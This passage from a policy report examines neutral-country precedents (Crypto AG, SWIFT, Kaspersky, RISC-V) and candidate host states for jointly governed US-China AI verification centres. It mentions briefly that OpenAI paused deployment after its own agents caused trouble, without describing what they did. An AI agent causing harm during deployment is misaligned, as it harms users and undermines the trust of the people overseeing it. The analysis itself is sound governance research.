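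Outsiders can't yet tell which of these is happening. They would need to know how many weeks passed between the end of training and the first use of each model, and which planned tests the company ran in that time. An embedded evaluator could record the safety team's plan before the model was finished, then compare it with what the team did. If companies that adopt a shared tool complete more of their planned tests than companies without it, the tool is making them more careful. If they complete the same tests and release sooner, it is helping them race more safely. Accidents should be counted across the whole industry as well as for each model, since the total could rise even if the rate per model falls.

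The pauses of 2026 are poor evidence that shared bodies work, because OpenAI paused after its own agents had caused trouble. Stronger evidence would be a company delaying a model because a competitor warned it, or because an evaluator objected when managers wanted to go ahead.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In an interview on his return from Shenzhen, Bessent praised the agreement on human control and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

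## Digital systems based in neutral countries: SWIFT, Crypto AG, Kaspersky and RISC-V

American and Chinese officials who distrust each other's equipment might both accept a system based in a neutral country. Others have tried this with cipher machines, bank messages, antivirus software and a chip standard. All four systems had some tie to Switzerland, although for one it was little more than a registered address. In each case, control depended on more than the organisation's legal seat, the country where it is registered and whose law governs it.

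### A Swiss company with secret owners

Crypto AG sold machines that encrypted diplomatic and military messages. Its Swedish owner, Boris Hagelin, had been cooperating with American intelligence since the 1950s. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, bought the company for $5.75 million on condition that the French stayed out, according to Daily Sabah (2020). The two agencies then hired the staff, designed the technology and directed the sales. Dark Reading's *CIA's Secret Ownership of Crypto AG Enabled Extensive Espionage* reports that more than 120 countries were customers, including Iran, India and Pakistan.

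Crypto AG made "strong" and "weak" machines. Both scrambled and unscrambled messages correctly, so customers saw nothing wrong. To read a strong machine's messages, an eavesdropper would have had to try an impossible number of keys (secret settings), but the weak machines had a flaw that made the work manageable for an intelligence agency.

Front companies in Liechtenstein hid the owners of Crypto AG. The CIA bought the BND's stake in the 1990s. When the shareholders liquidated the company in 2018, Liechtenstein law still kept their names secret, according to the Daily Herald.

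Crypto AG's Swiss base reassured many governments, but the Soviet Union and China never trusted its machines. The CIA wanted these two customers most, and their position was the closest to that of a great power asked to send its AI secrets to a neutral country.

### What the Swiss inquiry found

The Swiss federal police had several chances to expose Crypto AG. In 1977 the company's former head of research told them that American and German agencies owned it and had it weaken machines for export. It took army specialists until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine, which belonged to a neighbouring country. Its circuits did not match the user manual, but the specialists could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

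Iran then jailed one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, for nine months on suspicion of spying. He came home in January 1993, lost his job and drew press attention. In 1994 the police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two of them described any tampering. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German money in it, but closed the case the next year without learning who the owners were.

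*The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) told the full story of the operation in the Washington Post in February 2020. Two days later, the GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, opened an inquiry. According to its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 who owned the company, but told the police it had no sign that foreign agencies were behind it. The service was collecting technical details to read messages from the weak machines too, and later received such details with American consent. No defence minister learned of this until 2019.

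The GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's actions. It found that the cooperation had been legal and that Swiss law still allowed the service to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign agency to spy on other countries. It asked that the government be told of any such arrangement and decide which ones needed its own approval.

The GPDel pointed out that Switzerland's neutral image makes companies based there attractive cover for foreign spies. A neutral site for checking AI agreements would be attractive for the same reason. Its users also couldn't count on a public outcry to deter abuse. According to Swissinfo, hardly any of the governments that Crypto AG had deceived protested, because complaining would have meant admitting their own carelessness.

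### How control of a hub becomes a weapon

The CIA exploited Crypto AG at first with its owner's consent, and later as an owner itself. A government can also exploit a network without its owners' consent if it has power over the network's hub. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how, using SWIFT as one of its main cases.

SWIFT carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks founded it in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels, which avoided a choice between New York and London. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Connecting every pair of institutions directly would take about 60 million lines, but with a central hub each institution needs only one. Every new member also makes the hub more useful to the rest, so anyone building a rival network has to persuade thousands of banks to move at about the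 same time.

Farrell and Newman describe two ways a government can use such a hub. It can read the information that passes through, which they call the "panopticon effect", or cut an opponent off from everyone else on the network, which they call the "chokepoint effect". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, treats the resulting power as a bargaining advantage, so a government may benefit from a hub without ever cutting anyone off.

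A government with power over a hub also needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. The United States had these for finance. It could also collect data from the American companies that dominate the internet, but it had no comparable way to make them cut off a whole country, and it thought an open internet served its interests. If two governments have power over a hub, they may have to act together.

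Farrell and Newman test the plausibility of their theory on two cases, both with the United States near the centre. They limit the theory to networks with few alternatives, since a buyer of an ordinary commodity can go to another seller. A single trusted data centre for AI inspections would have no alternative. Its host could copy the samples that passed through, or close the building and leave both sides unable to check anything.

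### SWIFT's data moves to Switzerland

In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury issued subpoenas and SWIFT gave in. Although SWIFT had its headquarters in Belgium, it was poorly placed to resist because it kept a complete second copy of its records in Virginia.

The New York Times revealed the programme in 2006. SWIFT then built a data centre in Switzerland, and from the end of 2009 it could store messages between European banks without keeping a copy in the United States. The Treasury could no longer get these messages with an American subpoena and had to ask the European Union. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected a temporary agreement, and the Treasury went without most of this data for several months.

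A new agreement took effect that August. The Treasury now sends its requests through Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks that they meet the agreed conditions. Farrell and Newman report that the US government had sent its most senior officials to argue for the programme, and that most European leaders quietly approved of it as long as they received some of the intelligence. Moving the data gave Europeans a say over American access and added some rules, but the surveillance continued because the governments that could now refuse access did not want to.

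### Iran and Russia lose access

In 2010, 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT. In early 2012, a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving them. The EU, which had its own worries about Iran's nuclear programme, then banned SWIFT from serving Iranian banks on the EU's sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them in March. Regaining access to SWIFT became one of Iran's main demands in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

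The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and again threatened to punish SWIFT. This time the EU wanted Iran to stay connected. SWIFT cut off the main Iranian banks anyway, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. SWIFT is based in Belgium, which opposed the cut-off, but its member banks depended too heavily on their American business to risk losing it.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect seven Russian banks in March 2022, and added Sberbank, the country's largest, in June. SWIFT's data centre in Switzerland did not prevent this, because EU law binds the Belgian company that runs it.

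Russia had begun building its own messaging system in 2014, when Western politicians first talked of cutting it off from SWIFT. The system kept messages moving between Russian banks, though few foreign banks had joined. A country that fears others will use a hub against it has a reason to prepare a substitute. A substitute for SWIFT mainly weakens later sanctions. But if rivals prepared to lose access to a shared AI site, they would want spare computing power at home, which the agreement might be meant to limit.

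### Kaspersky opens its code in Zurich

Kaspersky, a Moscow company, makes antivirus software. Such software needs deep access to a computer because it reads files, sends suspicious ones back for study and installs updates several times a day. In 2017 American officials feared that Russian intelligence was using this access, and the US government removed Kaspersky's products from federal agencies. The company denied helping any government to spy, and nobody has published proof that it planted a backdoor.

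To win back trust, Kaspersky opened a "transparency centre" in Zurich in November 2018, where governments and business customers could read its source code, build the program from it and compare the result with the version on sale. By the end of 2020 the company had also moved its processing of suspicious files to Zurich for users in Europe, North America and several Asian countries. It also hired outside auditors to examine its procedures.

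These measures went further than a change of address. A reviewer could look for a backdoor in the code, and Russian police could no longer get the files just by raiding a Moscow data centre. But the owner and many engineers were still in Russia, where the government could put pressure on them. A review also covered only the version the reviewer had seen, and the next update might arrive within hours.

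Germany's cybersecurity agency advised against using Kaspersky's software in March 2022 because Russia might force the company to carry out an attack. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned new sales to Americans from 20 July and updates from 29 September. Kaspersky had offered to let a trusted outsider verify its products, but the department decided that only a ban would be enough. It objected to what the Russian government could make the company do, and verifying that the code was clean would not change that.

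Kaspersky's departure from the United States showed how much control a company has over computers that accept its updates. In September 2024, Kaspersky used its software to install another firm's antivirus program, UltraAV, on customers' computers. It had emailed them about the change of supplier, but some said they did not know that a new program would install itself. The replacement was legitimate, but a hostile government could have used the same update system to install harmful software.

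### RISC-V changes its address

RISC-V is an instruction set, the list of basic commands that a processor understands. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began developing it in 2010, and anyone may design chips that use it without paying for a licence. Its governing body was registered in Delaware until March 2020, when it became a Swiss association. The body's chief executive at the time, Calista Redmond, said that members abroad worried about American trade restrictions, although none had yet affected its work.

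In May 2019, after the US government restricted trade with the Chinese company Huawei, the IEEE, a New York engineering body that also sets technical standards, barred Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, after American officials clarified the rules. A Swiss association is less exposed to such restrictions, and its members can settle their disputes under Swiss law.

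RISC-V's move from Delaware to Switzerland changed little else. American export rules apply to American citizens and companies wherever they work, and to much American technology after it has left the country. The rules mostly exempt published technology, and that exemption already covered RISC-V when it was based in Delaware. Publishing the standard has probably done more than the move to keep it available to Chinese designers, because engineers everywhere already have copies that nobody can take back.

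In October 2023 American legislators from both parties called for restrictions on RISC-V. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted American companies to need a licence before working with Chinese organisations on it. The next month 18 members of Congress asked the administration how it would stop China from dominating the technology. The Commerce Department said in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks, but by mid-2025 it had issued no rule aimed at the standard. A licence rule would have applied to many of the association's most important contributors, even though the association is registered in Switzerland. It might also have split RISC-V into American and Chinese versions.

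An open standard also does not guarantee that a company can get its chips made. Sophgo, a Chinese company, designs RISC-V processors and used the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after investigators found a chip made for it inside a Huawei AI processor, and in January 2025 the US government put Sophgo on its trade blacklist. Sophgo could still use the RISC-V standard, but it had lost access to the best factories.

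### What would have prevented the failures?

| | What the location protected | What it left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | The company's reputation | Customers, to owners they could not identify |
| SWIFT | European messages from direct American subpoenas | Data the EU agreed to share, and banks that Washington or Brussels wanted cut off |
| Kaspersky | Users' files from seizure in Moscow | Updates written by people within Russia's reach |
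| RISC-V | The governing body from some American orders | American contributors, and the supply of finished chips |

Crypto AG would not name its owners, and customers could have taken that as a warning and refused to buy. But an intelligence agency can find someone respectable to pose as the owner, so buyers also needed a way to check the machines. The Swiss government apparently never received a machine with weakened encryption, and the GPDel, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight body, thought it important that Swiss experts could test the machines and influence their design. Other buyers could not infer from the Swiss results that their own machines were secure, because the company knew which country each machine was going to and could weaken only some of them.

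Buyers could have closed that gap by drawing their machines at random from a common stock. If 30 per cent of the stock were weak, a buyer who tested 10 machines would have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one weak machine. If each test recognised a weak machine only half the time, the chance would still be 80 per cent. However, the tests might be even less reliable. In 2020 the Swiss government's cybersecurity chief advised that checking cipher machines before export would take a lot of time and probably be inconclusive. It is safer for rivals to design the equipment together from the start, as some researchers propose for the processors that would guard against backdoors in AI chips.

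SWIFT's members could have limited the surveillance by keeping every copy of their records out of the United States from the beginning. Encrypting more of each message would have helped too, although a hub needs at least a readable destination to route it. Neither step would have prevented SWIFT from disconnecting banks. For that, banks would have needed a second network that worked just as well, or a rule that several governments had to consent before any disconnection. The rule would have had to bind the United States too, which in 2018 got SWIFT to disconnect banks against the EU's wishes.

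The host can also interrupt a service for its own political reasons. After the Crypto AG scandal, Switzerland stopped approving exports by the company's successors, though its own export officials had found no legal ground for refusing. The GPDel thought the delay probably breached the state's duty of good faith to the companies. Users of a shared AI site would therefore want a treaty limiting the host's right to close it, and a court outside the host country to hear complaints.

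An independent body could have checked every Kaspersky update, built it from the source code and signed it, with customers' computers set to reject unsigned updates. This would have worked poorly for antivirus software, because a new virus can spread widely during the review. Equipment that checks compliance with AI agreements should rarely need a change within hours, so its two users could require that both sign every update before it runs, and accept a week's delay.

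The two governments could also follow RISC-V's example by publishing the equipment's design, so that neither could withdraw it from the other. Publication cannot protect the secret samples inside a data centre, which would still depend on who ran the building and who could give those people orders.

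## Which countries could host: Switzerland, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the Gulf states

A host state would control the roads, power lines and police outside a shared AI site, even if American and Chinese engineers designed the site together and both governments had to sign every update. Switzerland, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the Gulf states each have some of what a host would need.

How much power a host must supply depends on what the rivals want to keep there. A centre that re-runs samples of AI work might use 10,000 chips, which would draw about 14 megawatts, and any of these countries could supply that. An arrangement like Plan A, in which each side leaves most of its new chips abroad as collateral, would need many gigawatts.

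### What a host would need

1. Both rivals have to accept the country, and go on accepting it after a change of government in any of the three capitals.
2. It needs electricity, and chips that both rivals trust, with replacements for years to come.
3. It has to protect the building from thieves, saboteurs and missiles, including those of countries that have nothing to do with the agreement.
4. Its law has to keep its own police and courts out.
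5. It has to be able to refuse a demand from Washington or Beijing, for instance to copy the other side's data.

Legal immunity is probably the easiest of these to arrange, because governments have already done it for computers. Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps backups of important state databases in a Luxembourg data centre. Estonia's part of the building is protected much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without permission.

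The Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which holds money and gold for central banks, has similar protection from the Swiss authorities. But immunity limits only what the host can do, and the bank itself suspended Russia's central bank from its services in March 2022. The owners of a shared AI centre would need their own rules to stop one of them from shutting out the other.

A host country's ability to refuse a great power's demands is the hardest quality to judge in advance, because nobody sees it until a crisis. The best available evidence is how each government responded the last time a great power pressured it.

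### Two AI blocs

In 2026 that pressure came partly through two new international groups. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals for AI, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. China had proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. WAICO is based in Shanghai and works on AI rules, technical standards and help for developing countries. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

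Washington does not want countries to join both. In August, Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to 35 governments stating that Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters could not establish when or in what form the letter would go out, according to its story in The Indian Express, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*. By late October the department was saying much the same in public, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*.

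Chinese officials have also lobbied Southeast Asian governments, reportedly offering them "exclusive privileges" for backing WAICO. The Singapore scholar Dylan Loh says in NTU's *China and US push Southeast Asia over their AI blocs* (2026) that such pressure is not new, but the great powers are now much more willing to apply it publicly.

On 15 November the United States and nine other Pax Silica members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprinted. They reaffirmed their cooperation in protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". A shared centre would give Chinese inspectors access to advanced American chips, so a signatory that wanted to host the centre would first need Washington to agree that this access was not "undue".

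The table shows which candidates are founding members of WAICO, based on the list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*.

| | Signed the San Francisco Declaration | Founding member of WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | No | No |
| Singapore | Yes | No, but considering an invitation |
| Kazakhstan | No, though it belongs to Pax Silica | Yes |
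| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No |
| Qatar | Yes | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No |
| Oman | No | Yes |

### The chip supplier's veto

None of the candidates makes advanced AI chips. American export rules cover most of the world's supply, including chips made in Taiwan, because the chip designs and manufacturing machines depend on American technology. Sellers need a licence for many destinations, and the US government can set conditions on who uses the chips and for what. A host with land, power and a good immunity law could therefore still have no chips if the US government refused a licence.

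In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world while largely exempting 18 close allies. None of the four candidates was among the 18, not even Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with its limits, but the law that authorized it is still in force.

The veto continues after the first delivery, because chips fail and go out of date and the host would need further licences every few years. New rules can also change who may use the chips the host already has. The Commerce Department's November restrictions cover chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, so Chinese inspectors might need an exemption to use American chips in a neutral country.

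The American veto could also apply to chips bought from China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American export rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to develop or make them. A centre that checked both sides' work would need some Chinese chips to re-run Chinese calculations, so Washington might have to approve the Chinese half of the equipment as well.

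All this matters less if the United States has signed the agreement and wants the centre to work, because it could then license everything quickly. China would still worry that the United States might withhold replacements during a later quarrel, and could ask for several years' worth of spares at the start. Supplying that many spares in advance is feasible for a centre with 10,000 chips but not for a hostage arrangement with millions.

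### Switzerland

Switzerland will host the next big international summit on governing AI in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The federal communications office, BAKOM, describes the plans in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The two priorities are using AI for prosperity and making its use safe and trustworthy. The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who headed CERN from 2016 to 2025, including when it cut ties with Russian institutes. The published plans don't cover computing that rival states would share.

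Switzerland has experience running large computers. The national supercomputing centre in Lugano operates Alps, a research machine with more than 10,000 Nvidia processors, which is about the size a checking centre might need. But university researchers share Alps, and neither rival would load its best model onto a machine with so many users. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) also reports complaints from people the foundation consulted that the country lacks commercial-grade AI computing certified for private or regulated work. Former army bunkers in the Swiss mountains could offer physical security, and some already contain data centres.

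Many participants in the same consultation named neutrality as a main reason to trust Switzerland. Others thought the country's real strength was "structural credibility", earned through lasting institutions such as its federal system, its central bank and FINMA, the financial regulator.

The second view fits recent history better. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia four days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. That August, Russia rejected a Swiss offer to represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying that Switzerland was no longer neutral. A neutral host needs the rivals to believe in its neutrality, and Russia had stopped believing in Switzerland's, even though Swiss lawyers can argue that neutrality only rules out military help. China would have to consider whether Switzerland would also join European sanctions if China blockaded Taiwan.

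In 2025 a Swiss court ruled that FINMA, the financial regulator, had acted unlawfully when it wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse bonds in 2023. The ruling is a reason to trust the regulator less and the courts more, since they were willing to overrule it. But courts and regulators can do little about secrets that never reach them. In the Crypto AG affair, the Swiss intelligence service kept what it knew from the police for decades.

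Switzerland may also find it hard to refuse Washington. In August 2025 the United States put a 39 per cent tariff on Swiss goods. In November it agreed to lower the rate to 15 per cent, and Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in America. Under similar pressure, the Swiss government might agree to close a data centre that employed only a few dozen people.

Switzerland was not among the seven founders of the European Future AI Initiative, although the Centre for Future Generations had wanted it as an early member of its "CERN for AI". The founders could still admit it. Exclusion would deprive Swiss researchers of partners and computing time, but it might make Switzerland a more convincing host, since the country would have no stake in a competing laboratory.

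### Singapore

American and Chinese AI companies already operate in Singapore. In *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*, Ang (2026) reports for Fortune that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have opened laboratories there for applied AI, Anthropic is hiring, and Tencent has increased its investment. Most of this work involves selling and adapting products, which companies can do without bringing their most valuable model weights into the country. Their presence therefore shows that Singapore is a convenient place to do business, but it is little evidence of whether a rival would trust the country with secrets.

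In April 2025 Singapore also held a conference where scientists from leading American companies and Chinese institutions helped draw up the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. The list covers assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after release. It helped researchers from rival countries agree on what was worth studying, but it did not require anyone to share or delay a model.

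The case of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, shows that a foreign government can intervene in the sale of a company based in Singapore. Manus's parent company moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025, partly to avoid Western regulatory scrutiny, and sold itself to Meta for $2 billion that December. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the parties to undo the sale. Ang explains that the company's Singaporean status made no difference, because it still had enough of a presence in China for Beijing to claim jurisdiction.

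A treaty would avoid part of this problem, since China would have consented to the shared site. But the site would need Chinese engineers, and their government could still pressure them. A technology executive told Ang that researchers at some of his Chinese customers cannot leave the country without informing the government. The United States also has power over Singapore. In June 2026, it barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos model, a ban that threatened Singapore's access to the best American systems.

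Singapore was a founding signatory of Pax Silica and has been invited to join WAICO. In September its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told parliament that the decision would depend on WAICO's aims and Singapore's wider relations with China, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*. Joining WAICO while remaining in Pax Silica would be good evidence that Singapore can resist pressure. Staying out of WAICO would be harder to interpret, because the government might see little benefit in joining.

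Beijing also has reason to be cautious because American ships and aircraft use Singapore's military bases under an agreement that runs until 2035. The island is short of land and power. The government stopped approving most new data centres in 2019 and later lifted the ban only gradually. In 2024 it planned at least 300 megawatts of extra capacity, enough for roughly 210,000 H100s. Singapore could therefore easily host a checking centre, but not a large share of either superpower's chips.

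### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both the American and Chinese AI blocs. Its AI minister signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington in June 2026, three weeks before the country helped found WAICO in Shanghai. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an article from the London defence institute RUSI, explains that the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

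Kazakhstan's largest project is a "Data Center Valley" at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. The minister says the site will have 100,000 AI chips and cost $10 billion. The first 186 megawatts should be ready in 2027. The developer, Firebird, is American and a partner of Nvidia, so this is a commercial project with an American supplier rather than shared infrastructure. According to RUSI, both of the country's national supercomputers also use Nvidia chips, and the first launched late because the government had to wait for an American export licence.

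The US government regards Kazakhstan's membership in both blocs as a reason for distrust, even though it seems to show the acceptance a host needs. Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told The Korea Times that the country was in a "very precarious spot". Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did more than a dozen other members of Pax Silica, so its absence does not prove that Washington is punishing it.

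Kazakhstan's geography is a more lasting problem. The country has long borders with Russia and China and no access to the open sea, so the nuclear fuel bank there needed transit agreements with both. A shared AI centre would also depend on neighbouring countries to let heavy equipment through, although the chips could be flown in.

In January 2022, when protests in Kazakhstan turned violent, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev asked a Russian-led alliance for troops, and the government shut down the internet. The troops left within weeks. That June, sitting next to Vladimir Putin, Tokayev publicly declined to recognise the Russian-backed breakaway regions of Ukraine. Kazakhstan can therefore refuse Russia on some questions, but its government has also needed Russian soldiers to restore order, and American officials would consider that before sending model weights to Ekibastuz.

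### The Gulf states

The Gulf states have the money, land and energy for the largest sites. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, describes the terms as of that October. The Emirati company G42 would pay for and own the campus, while American companies would run most of the AI systems inside.

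A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's newest chips a year, of which 400,000 would go to American companies operating there. According to Chavez, the United States was expected to exclude Chinese technology and staff, and to require activity logs and a right of American inspection. Five months after the announcement, the US government had not authorised the chips for the campus.

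American logging and inspection rights might be a useful start for verification. But the ban on Chinese staff and technology would rule out joint inspection, because Chinese engineers could not enter the building to check the machines or bring their own equipment. To make such a campus a shared facility, Washington would have to change the conditions on which it supplied the chips.

The UAE's past choices suggest it would struggle to refuse. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies, which went beyond what its 2024 agreement with Microsoft required. Saudi Arabia has kept more options open. Its state-owned AI company, Humain, has a deal with Nvidia, but in September 2026 it launched a platform built on a Chinese open model. Using a Chinese model is easier than hosting Chinese inspectors, because anyone can download the model.

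Good relations with both Washington and Beijing are not enough to protect a host, since a third country may attack it. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, interrupting services for customers in the region. Neither country had joined the American and Israeli attack on Iran, but both host American forces. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm their rivals.

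Air defences reduce this danger but cannot remove it. If they stop 95 per cent of drones and an attacker sends 20 at one building, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. If they stop 99 per cent, the chance is still 18 per cent. Shared ownership might discourage some attackers, since Iran would not want to destroy property that belonged partly to China, its main oil customer. But a drone could still hit a shared site by mistake, or because the site stood next to an American one. Unlike a small checking centre, 5 gigawatts of chips and cooling equipment could not go underground.

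### Has anyone offered?

Switzerland and Singapore have strong institutions and room for a small checking centre, while the Gulf has the electricity for a hostage arrangement but depends heavily on American permission. None of them now hosts anything close to computing that two rivals govern together. Unlike a summit, which ends after two days and leaves nothing secret behind, a jointly governed site would have guards from both governments and could hold copies of their models, and the host would have to keep its own police out.

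In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let a foreign government run a data centre on Saudi soil under that government's own law, like Estonia's site in Luxembourg. This deals with legal immunity, but each centre would answer to one foreign government, and the draft did not create a place for two rivals to check each other.

On 21 September 2026, Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries called on United Nations members to explore an international institution that would set standards for frontier AI and enable verification, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Neither the United States nor China joined the call. Singapore would be a plausible host for such an institution, but its support for the idea does not amount to an offer to host it.

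None of the summit plans, company investments or national data centres described here amounts to an offer to host computing under joint American and Chinese control, though a government could have made one privately. Governments have good reasons to hesitate. The centre would be a military target and would put the host at risk of a quarrel with a superpower, yet it might employ few people. The host would also be offering to check an agreement that Washington and Beijing have not made.

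A cheaper first offer would be a test building with a few hundred chips and no secret models, where American and Chinese engineers would try to break into each other's equipment. The host would still need export licences from Washington and Beijing's permission for the Chinese engineers to travel. Asking for these would help show whether either government would accept that country as a host.
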